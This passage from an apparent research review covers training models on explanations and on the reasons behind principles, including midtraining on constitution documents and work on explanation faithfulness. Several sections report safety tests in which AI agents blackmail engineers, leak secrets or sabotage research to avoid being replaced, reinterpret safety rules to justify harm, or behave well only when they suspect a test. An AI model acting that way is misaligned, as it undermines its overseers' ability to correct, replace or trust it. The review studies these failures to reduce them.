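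The same group later trained agents without trial and error. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), agents learned by imitating recordings of a hand-written expert program. They learned the wand task, and learned it more readily when they also predicted explanations. They also handled rooms where all three features had the hard set-up, although at most two had it in training. In a repeat of the ambiguous-data experiment, the agents again chose by whichever feature their explanations had named.

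These experiments all took place in small worlds, where software with perfect knowledge of the rules wrote every sentence from fixed templates. People's explanations vary in wording and can be incomplete or wrong. The agents also needed many repetitions of similar sentences, while a person can often learn from one. The 2021 paper adds that people may have no good explanation to give for some problems, such as predicting protein structures. In such cases, an extra output probably does less harm than a strict constraint, because the agent can still act on features that nobody has named.

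### Newer agents

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 60 gridworld puzzles in which the agent must work out hidden rules for making objects. Its agents predict a templated account of their position, their goal and next subgoal, whether their last action helped, and what they are carrying. They did better than otherwise identical agents that didn't make these predictions on all 15 puzzles of medium difficulty and on 40% of the hard ones. Both kinds of agent solved the easy puzzles, and neither solved the hardest.

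On a few puzzles, the researchers also tested agents that predicted only part of the account. Agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did poorly, but agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well. Much of the benefit thus seems to have come from tracking the situation rather than learning the task's purpose.

Nasir and colleagues describe the predicted text as a readable account of what the agent believes. But the network is trained to make most of this text match the simulator's true state, so the text's accuracy shows what information the network holds, not whether the agent acts on it. The training target for the line about the last action is an exception, because it comes from the agent's own estimate of future reward.

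The method helped less in a much larger network. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) used a robot-control model of about a billion parameters, already trained on images and text. Each robot recording came with written reasoning, such as plans and object locations. Training the model on reasoning and actions side by side, the closest match to the odd-one-out method, improved performance by only 1.9%. Training it on the reasoning first and then the actions improved performance by 5.4%.

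They suspect that in side-by-side training the model learns to predict reasoning and actions with largely separate parameters, so better features for one do not help the other. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the odd-one-out agents may have benefited from being small, since their sentences and actions had to share the same 512 numbers.

### Language models

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains language models with essentially the same formula, adding a weighted explanation loss to the label loss. Its models also need no explanation at test time. In this line of work, a larger language model usually writes the explanations. Accuracy has tended to rise, though less than it did for the agents, and the controls provide mixed evidence about the cause.

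Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on reading and reasoning questions, using an explanation head only in training. Average scores rose by between 0.65% and 5.47%, in single training runs. The content of the explanations clearly mattered for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 77.3 to 81.6 but fell to 65.1 when the explanations belonged to other questions.

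The word order and grammar of explanations may not matter. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small models to give an answer and then an explanation. On one set of commonsense questions, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone and 70.9% when trained with explanations. It still scored 69.6% when the words of each explanation were in random order. Training with a few key words from each explanation worked about as well as training with the whole text.

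Some of the benefit of explanations doesn't require the right words. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations, and explanations helped in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating scale. They then replaced the explanations with words drawn at random from the whole pool of explanations. For ratings of how natural a conversation sounded, the random words reduced error about a third as much as real explanations did. Random sentences did not help the odd-one-out agents, so a gain in accuracy is weaker evidence that a language model has learned the reason than it is for those agents.

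None of these three studies trained a model on data that fitted several rules and then tested which rule it had learned. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, came closer. They trained models of six sizes to give reasons with their answers, then tested them on cases where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. This training could make models more robust when data were scarce, but tended to make them less robust when data were plentiful.

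Lampinen and Chan's team also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on a written version of the wand task. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, and the test used the third. The model succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This is a harder generalisation than the agents faced, but the model read the explanations in its prompt and was not trained to produce them. So the evidence that explanations used only as training targets decide which rule a learner adopts comes mainly from small agents. For language models, the nearest evidence comes from training on documents that state the reasons for a principle.

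### Sentences that say what to ignore

Robot researchers have used sentences to resolve the same ambiguity by constraining the learned reward. A person who guides a robot arm around a laptop may want it to avoid the laptop, stay near the table or both. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any resulting change in the learned reward, much as the gradient penalty does for marked pixels.

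The method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It relies on the language model to judge relevance as the person would. The penalty is gentler than deleting the irrelevant numbers, so a wrong mark does less damage. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses people's spoken or written corrections to determine which features the reward can use, and their demonstrations to determine how much weight each feature gets.

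## Assistants trained on the reasons behind their principles

Companies that build chat assistants usually write down how the assistant should behave. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has a constitution. The companies then usually fine-tune the model on example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document asks. Like the rewards in the odd-one-out rooms, these examples could fit several principles, and they don't show which one the company had in mind.

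Two Anthropic studies from May 2026 included the reasons for an assistant's principles in its training text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents that discuss the principles before training them on any examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also used such documents, and changed the examples so that the assistant explained its choices.

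People wrote most of the principles, and language models wrote nearly all the text that the trained models learned from. *Claude's constitution* credits Askell with most of its text, Carlsmith with significant parts, and several Claude models with contributions. Li and colleagues wrote their own principles for their experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also wrote instructions for the models that produced the training text, including complaints about early drafts, such as that the imaginary users introduced themselves by name too often. For that work, Claude picked out principles from the constitution, invented situations that would test them, wrote the users' questions and the assistant's answers, and revised both. The trained model learns from Claude's elaboration of the human reasons.

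### The same cheese preferences, two different values

After a model has been pretrained on a huge collection of text, Li and colleagues add a stage called midtraining, in which the model learns in the same way from synthetic documents that discuss the principles and the reasons for them. The model then trains on example conversations.

To test whether the documents affect what a model learns from the examples, the team used conversations in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could hold these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or for no further reason. The team wrote one set of principles that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents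 about the first set and another copy on documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

The first copy then preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. The design resembles the experiment in which game-playing agents adopted whichever rule their explanations named, except that here the copies were trained on the reasons first, through documents.

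There is a less interesting way to get part of this result. Documents that praise affordability could make a model favour cheap things whether or not it ever sees a cheese conversation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they ask whether

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

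Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with the documents, 55% with the cheese conversations and 80% with both. The documents alone add 10 points and the cheese conversations alone add 5, so with no interaction the model would pick the affordable item 65% of the time after both. The formula gives the interaction as the remaining 15 points.

They ran the experiment on six open models with both values. Of the twelve results, the interaction was clearly positive in six, barely positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For their Llama model, it was +0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability. In three of the six models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each model only once, while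 Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. The original result still clearly shows that reasons can settle an ambiguity, but the effect depends a good deal on the model.

### From cheese to blackmail

The safety tests in both studies come from scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025. A model works as an email agent for a fictional company. The emails show that the company may replace the model, and they give it a way to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets or blackmailing an engineer. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model does the harmful thing. The shorter account of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

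For this test, Li and colleagues wrote principles about self-preservation, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges with no tools, so they were very different from the email scenarios. The comparison method fine-tunes the model on demonstrations that include written reasoning about the principles.

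| Model | Before | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents helped the older model a lot and the newer model modestly. They also helped when the demonstrations contained no reasoning, and on both models, documents combined with these demonstrations worked better than demonstrations with reasoning. Developers may prefer this combination because training directly on a model's written reasoning can change what that reasoning reveals. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and found rates close to the published ones, so the basic result doesn't depend only on the developer's measurements.

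The advantage shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations for the same result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. But with enough of these demonstrations, Qwen3 came close to zero without any documents, so a company that already trains heavily on reasoning might gain little from midtraining. Li and colleagues accept this, but point out that both methods had reached the bottom of the scale, so only a harder test could show whether a difference remains.

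### Explaining the rules or adding more of them

Some companies favor giving models explicit rules, and others favor explaining values to them. Until recently, the debate was mostly philosophical. Supporters of explanation argue that a model can use the reasons to work out what to do when no rule applies, while supporters of more rules argue that values are vague and leave a model too much freedom.

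Li and colleagues compared three versions of the same five rules. The first gave only the rules and what they required. The second added the reasons behind each rule. The third was as long as the second, but split each rule into many subrules instead of giving reasons. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both additions lowered misalignment. They differed most clearly in what the team calls policy misuse, where the model reinterprets a safety rule in its written reasoning to justify a harmful act.

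| Model | Rules only | With subrules | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that a rule's purpose excludes interpretations that would defeat that purpose, while a longer list of rules gives a model more wording to reinterpret. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one set of rules and two models of the same family, and the gap between reasons and subrules is only 2 points on Qwen3. The measure also depends on the model's written reasoning, which may not be what led it to act.

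### Demonstrations that include the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude write thousands of situations in which an assistant with a strong goal finds an unethical way to reach it. They ran the model on these and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which it declined to take it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

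Next they gave the model an extra instruction while it generated the answers, for example to consider the role of AI agents carefully, admit uncertainty, and argue openly against an unjust rule but leave the final decision to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined in every transcript they kept, but now it usually discussed why. In one of the original transcripts, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats spends most of its answer on the merits of a rival system and rejects sabotage in a sentence. With the instruction, an assistant in a similar position lists its obligations and plans to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. Training on the best version of these transcripts brought the misalignment rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%.

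This is the study's best evidence that the reasons caused the difference, since the assistant does the right thing in both sets of transcripts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the extra instruction also changed the tone of the answers and some of the actions, such as raising an objection where the assistant had previously said nothing.

The team distrusted even the 3%, because a model trained on near copies of a test may just learn to pass the test. As an alternative, they used conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an automated response in 2019 cut off 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approval, and recommends that operations staff, executives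 and possibly regulators make the decision together.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered misalignment as much as training on the 85 million tokens that resembled the test. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trained a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic did not train on such scenarios.

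After the advice training, the model also used the way of arguing it had learned from other people's problems in its own situation, the blackmail scenario. Models without this training often called blackmail a grey area and went ahead because their goal was important. The trained model listed five options, rejected the threat as manipulative, and accepted being replaced because the company's leaders had legitimately decided on it.

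Claude produced the advice in several steps, and the team retrained the model with some of them left out. The last step, which mattered most, had a fresh copy of Claude read each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as before any training. Compared with the full process, skipping the revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. So training on advice about hard dilemmas does little unless the answers are good. But the rewriting may have improved the assistant's conclusions as well as its reasons, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

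Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, partly tested whether the content matters or only the careful manner. They used nearly the same method to produce advice and stories from two texts, Claude's constitution and a handbook on careful work that contained no values. They trained a small add-on to an open model on each set, then subtracted the handbook's add-on from the constitution's to remove whatever the two had in common, such as format and tone. The remainder still almost completely eliminated leaks in email scenarios that tempted the model to reveal embarrassing information. A summary of the constitution in the model's prompt worked less well in those scenarios and had no significant effect on a wider set of misalignment tests.

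### Documents or conversations

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, as Li and colleagues did. Claude planned about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided each into subtypes, then wrote and revised drafts. The team asked Claude for a range of opinions, including some criticism of the constitution. They also added fictional stories about well-behaved AI characters that include the characters' reasons for their decisions. Although none of this text targeted the blackmail test, training on a large mixture that emphasized stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

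To see whether the format mattered, the team asked Claude to turn each document into a conversation by writing a question that the document, lightly rephrased, would answer. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The team suggests that models pick up facts mainly from documents during pretraining, while conversations mostly teach them how an assistant answers. A conversation about an unfamiliar constitution might therefore teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about it. The team did not test this explanation directly.

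Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research in a test scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. If so, its good behaviour depended partly on the name. The stories were meant to improve what the model expects of AIs in general.

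### Reciting principles and acting on them

Models can memorise such a document. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values in late 2025. The text was not in the model's prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it came from training, and later published the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might recite the constitution without internalising it. To test for this, they compared many experimental models on recall of facts about the constitution, answers to open-ended questions, and behaviour in the blackmail test. After training on the documents, each model had only a small amount of general conversation training, none of it designed to teach it to act on the constitution. Models with better recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. The team concludes that the models had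 "somewhat" internalised the content.

The blackmail score matters most, because there is no reason to expect a model that had only memorised the text to do well on it. The correlation between recall and behaviour is weaker evidence, because the models differed mainly in how much text they had trained on, and more text could improve each separately.

The same study contains signs that the models had not fully adopted the constitution. They gave answers closer to it when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Adding good example conversations did not close this gap, which remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Further reinforcement learning improved recall but not the open-ended answers.

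Researchers at Google repeated the approach on Gemini 3 Flash. According to Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, their first midtrained models could list the traits in the documents but did not reliably show them in conversation. Getting the models to behave well took many more weeks of work on the data.

Baines and colleagues produced the sharpest separation. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which includes rules such as favouring crews with fewer voyages that year, and another describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then on 8,192 example assignments where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. In new cases where the charter favoured a more expensive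 crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The rate of following the charter fell to 13%. In conversation, though, both models knew the charter's rules and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Asking the models about their values would not have revealed which one usually ignored the charter.

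All 164 replacements point the same way, and the other 8,028 examples carry no information about what to do in a conflict, so the model followed the only direct evidence it had. This is still a problem for a method meant to make reasons outweigh flawed examples, since a real company's training data will contain mistakes too. The documents gave some protection on the blackmail-style tests. With 2% of the demonstrations reversed, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31% of cases if it had trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. With the documents and no reversed demonstrations, it misbehaved in 6%.

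A second experiment tested whether documents can teach a rule that no example shows. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and only the documents covered the other two. The large model followed those two rules in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two rules without working through cases.

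These charter rules differ from the explained values that Li and colleagues found most useful. The documents present the clerk's purpose as applying the charter exactly, and several rules are arbitrary tie-breakers. For example, a tie goes to the crew with more deferrals this quarter, which nobody could work out from the other rules. So the experiment tests whether a model applies a rule it has only read about, but provides little evidence about whether a reason helps it handle a new case.

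### Tests that a model may recognise

A model that realises it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, and training on thousands of documents about well-behaved AI could make it better at spotting tests. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* provides evidence of the first problem. During the blackmail test, its tool for turning activations into sentences produced descriptions of Claude suspecting a test, even when Claude had not mentioned any suspicion.

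Kutasov and colleagues can rule out one form of this. They experimented mainly on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so those models could not have read about them. The models could still notice that a situation looks contrived. The advice-trained model also improved on the broader assessment, which helps a little, but that assessment consists of artificial situations too.

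A reader of *Model Spec Midtraining* on LessWrong raised a deeper version of this worry. A model that already understands its own situation might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before the model has learned that it is an assistant, but conceded that a capable model might later work out that some documents were synthetic. The researcher added that the email tests were an exception, because the team started those from models that already knew they were assistants. The objection therefore applies most directly to the email tests, which produced the study's main safety result.

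The published scenarios are also becoming less useful as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran a blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario on four models from three companies and saw no harmful action in 48 total runs. It attributes this to companies now covering these scenarios in training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on blackmail, but it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so those two models' scores provide little evidence about whether teaching reasons helps. Anthropic also admits that its checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action by itself.

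### Results from other teams

OpenAI had already published a negative result in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs behave well, a second copy on documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had ordinary training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In realistic tasks with tools, they were indistinguishable on average, and on some tests the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

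Unlike Anthropic's documents, these showed AIs making choices in invented scenarios and did not set out the company's own principles. The OpenAI team also left out safety training, so no demonstrations followed to bring out what the documents had taught. Li and colleagues found that documents and demonstrations were each much less effective alone than together. The result is therefore better evidence against using stories in place of demonstrations than against explaining principles.

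The effect may not last. Kutasov and colleagues report that models trained on the constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, but the training environments were aimed at harmlessness, which pushes models in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training did not push in that direction, and the differences faded. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, likewise found that the gain from training on documents about a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

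Google DeepMind had mixed results with Gemini. Training on advice conversations improved the model's scores on all four safety tests, which included tasks with tools and long conversations with a simulated client suffering from delusions. Training on the documents improved most of these scores. The team got no benefit from documents for many weeks, and early attempts damaged the model's general abilities.

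They also found that models copy surface habits from synthetic text. In one case, they trained an assistant to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and it began asking even about "What is 1+1?" Each training example was reasonable, but too many were of the same kind. This is a mild form of style imitation, and the team now searches its data for repeated patterns before training.

The timing of the documents may matter too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Models that received the reflections from the start followed the constitution better and chose the safer option more often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Models that received them only at the end of pretraining followed the constitution less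 well and showed no gain on the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. These models are very small by current standards. The dilemmas also measure only which of two written options a model favours, so the study does not show how the models would act if they had access to an email account and a reason to misuse it.

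## Language models trained on written human reasons

The assistants trained on explained principles learned mostly from text that other models had written. In earlier work, people wrote the reasons for each example. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain the roughly 570,000 examples in SNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

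In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Written reasons are attractive for SNLI because some words in the hypothesis hint at the label, which gives networks a shortcut. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for example, appear mostly in contradictions. A network that never sees the premise can get 67% of the labels right, while guessing would get about a third. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations without seeing the premise, and fewer than 7 of the first 100 were correct. A correct explanation is therefore much harder to produce from the shortcut than a correct label.

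Workers first marked the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. For entailment and contradiction pairs, they had to mark at least one word in the premise, but for neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis. The team also searched for empty explanations, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and had workers redo the 11% that matched. In a sample of 1,000, the final error rate was just under 10%.

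### Explaining after the answer or before it

Camburu and colleagues trained two kinds of model. A predict-then-explain model chooses a label and then generates an explanation starting from that label, and its training loss combines label error and explanation error. An explain-then-predict model generates the explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from that explanation alone. This is possible because the workers' explanations nearly always reveal the label. A network given only the explanations predicted the right label 96.83% of the time.

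The team graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the predict-then-explain model, they counted only the pairs it had labeled correctly.

| Model | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention to individual words | 81.7% | 64.3% |

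The predict-then-explain figure is probably lower than it could have been, because the team chose that model's settings for label accuracy alone. Its explanations were also much worse on new kinds of text. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing, the model got 57% of the labels right, but only 1.9% of its explanations for those right labels were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic.

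These early results came from small networks trained largely from scratch. Pretrained language models soon wrote much more fluent explanations, which made it more urgent to find out whether an explanation had anything to do with the model's answer.

### Templates and contradictions

BLEU, a common measure, scores a text by the words and phrases it shares with reference texts. The 2018 predict-then-explain model's explanations scored 22.4 against two workers' explanations, and a third worker's scored 22.5 against the same two. Yet about two thirds of the model's explanations were wrong, and Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task.

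The explanations were easy to imitate partly because each label had its own sentence patterns. Workers often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. These patterns arose naturally from the task, without any instruction to use them. A model can therefore choose a label by any method, then fill in the matching pattern with words from the two sentences.

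Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, used the patterns to search for contradictions in the explain-then-predict model's explanations. They rewrote an explanation in another label's pattern or deleted its "not". "Dog is a type of animal" might become "Not every dog is animal." A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to hypotheses, then proposed a hypothesis that might make the model write the altered sentence.

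Given the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model explained its answer with "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis changed to "The guy is outside", it answered contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test examples. In a hand-checked sample, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The researchers found none when they read batches of ordinary test explanations, so the contradictions were uncommon in normal use. However, their search was simple, and a better one might find more.

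A contradiction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that detects a dog in a picture when answering one question but misses it when answering another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be accurate reports of a faulty process. In the snowboarding model, the label network takes only the explanation as input, so the explanation did determine the label. It is unclear why the first network generated that explanation, but it probably would not have generated contradictory explanations if it had a stable belief about snowboarding.

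### Whether the label and the explanation share a cause

A model that outputs both a label and an explanation could produce them through largely separate computations. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) introduced two tests for this and applied them to T5, a pretrained language model, after training it on human explanations from e-SNLI and from CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with written reasons.

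One test adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. If the label and the explanation depend on the same computation, both should get worse at about the same noise level. On the commonsense questions, label accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20.

The other test uses gradients to find the words that matter most to the label. The researchers hide those words, retrain the model, and check whether this hurts its explanations more than hiding random words does. They also run the test in reverse, hiding the words that matter to the explanation and measuring the labels. T5 passed both tests on all the datasets.

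Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could pass the word test while computing its label and its explanation separately, as long as both computations needed the word "stick". The noise test is weaker still, because at a variance of 20 the model's whole output began to turn into gibberish, so the noise would have degraded anything it produced. The results do rule out an explanation generator that ignores the evidence behind the label.

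### When an explanation gives away the answer

Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict a model's output. The observer makes predictions with and without the explanation. If the explanation accurately describes something about how the model decides, the predictions should be better with it.

But an explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer because its wording gives the answer away, which is called label leakage. An observer who reads "Just because A doesn't mean B" can answer "neutral" without seeing the sentences or learning anything about the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that tries to control for this.

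Let x be the input, ê the explanation and ŷ the model's output. Write 1[ŷ | x, ê] for a number that is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from x and ê, and 0 otherwise. The raw score is the average gain from adding the explanation:

raw = (1/N) Σᵢ (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, êᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ])

Subtracting the second term removes credit for outputs that the observer could guess from the input. To handle leakage, Hase and colleagues also show the observer the explanation alone. If it predicts the output, they count that explanation as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0). They then average the gain within each group and give the two groups equal weight:

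LAS₀ = average gain over the n₀ examples with k = 0

LAS₁ = average gain over the n₁ examples with k = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The equal weights stop a model from scoring high just by leaking on most examples. Suppose a model explains ten answers, and the table shows when an observer predicts each answer correctly.

| Examples | From the explanation alone | From the input alone | From both | Gain per example |
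|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 4–8 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | −1 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The observer gets six of the ten answers right from the input alone and eight right from the input and explanation together, so the raw score is +0.2. The first eight explanations leak the answer, and their average gain is 3/8, or 0.375. The last two don't leak, and their average gain is −1/2 because one of them misleads the observer. LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, ½ (0.375 − 0.5), or about −0.06. The raw score is positive only because of the explanations that leak the answer.

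The adjustment limits the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it, because the 0.375 still counts towards the score even if all of it came from templates. An explanation that leaks can still be a good reason, as the sentence about the stick and the empty hands is.

### Human and model explanations compared

Hase and colleagues used T5 as the observer and trained four kinds of model on human explanations, some for SNLI and some for commonsense questions. When it was given human explanations, the observer predicted the human answer. The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% margins.

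| Source of the explanations | SNLI | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Model that explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| Model that answers, then explains its answer | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Model that explains, then answers from the input and explanation | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Model that explains and answers separately | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

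The model that explained every possible answer did about as well as people on both tasks. The model that answered and explained separately did worst, and its explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. This fits the worry that answers and explanations come from separate computations, because nothing in that design ties the explanation to the answer the model gives. BLEU did not correlate with LAS.

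Wiegreffe and colleagues got a less favorable result for model explanations with a related score, which measures how much an explanation helps a model find the correct answer, regardless of what the explaining model answered. Human explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points, while T5's explanations lowered it by 1 to 6 points. The results differ partly because the scores measure different things. When a model answers wrongly and accurately explains its answer, the explanation helps someone predict the model's answer but makes the correct answer harder to find.

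Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings did not follow LAS. The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, so training on human ratings could easily reward leakage.

The weakest point of LAS is that on some tasks almost all explanations leak the label. About 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI do, so half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. *RORA* (2024) raises a similar objection and instead trains the observer to unlearn the leaked part. *REV* (2022) measures what an explanation adds beyond a sentence that only combines the input with the label.

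Large language models now often serve as observers, but they can score well without explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) balanced its tests so that the model under study was wrong half the time. An observer that always gave the correct answer would therefore score 50%. Language models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they also reproduced at least 40% of the model's errors. Adding explanations changed their scores little. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels like "Class 1" to prevent observers from using the original names, the best-scoring explanation was one that named the hidden class.

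Free text can leak the label, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives its observer only explanations about parts of the input, though it still trains the observer in the older style. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has observers predict the model's answer to a follow-up question, which an explanation of the original answer is less likely to give away.

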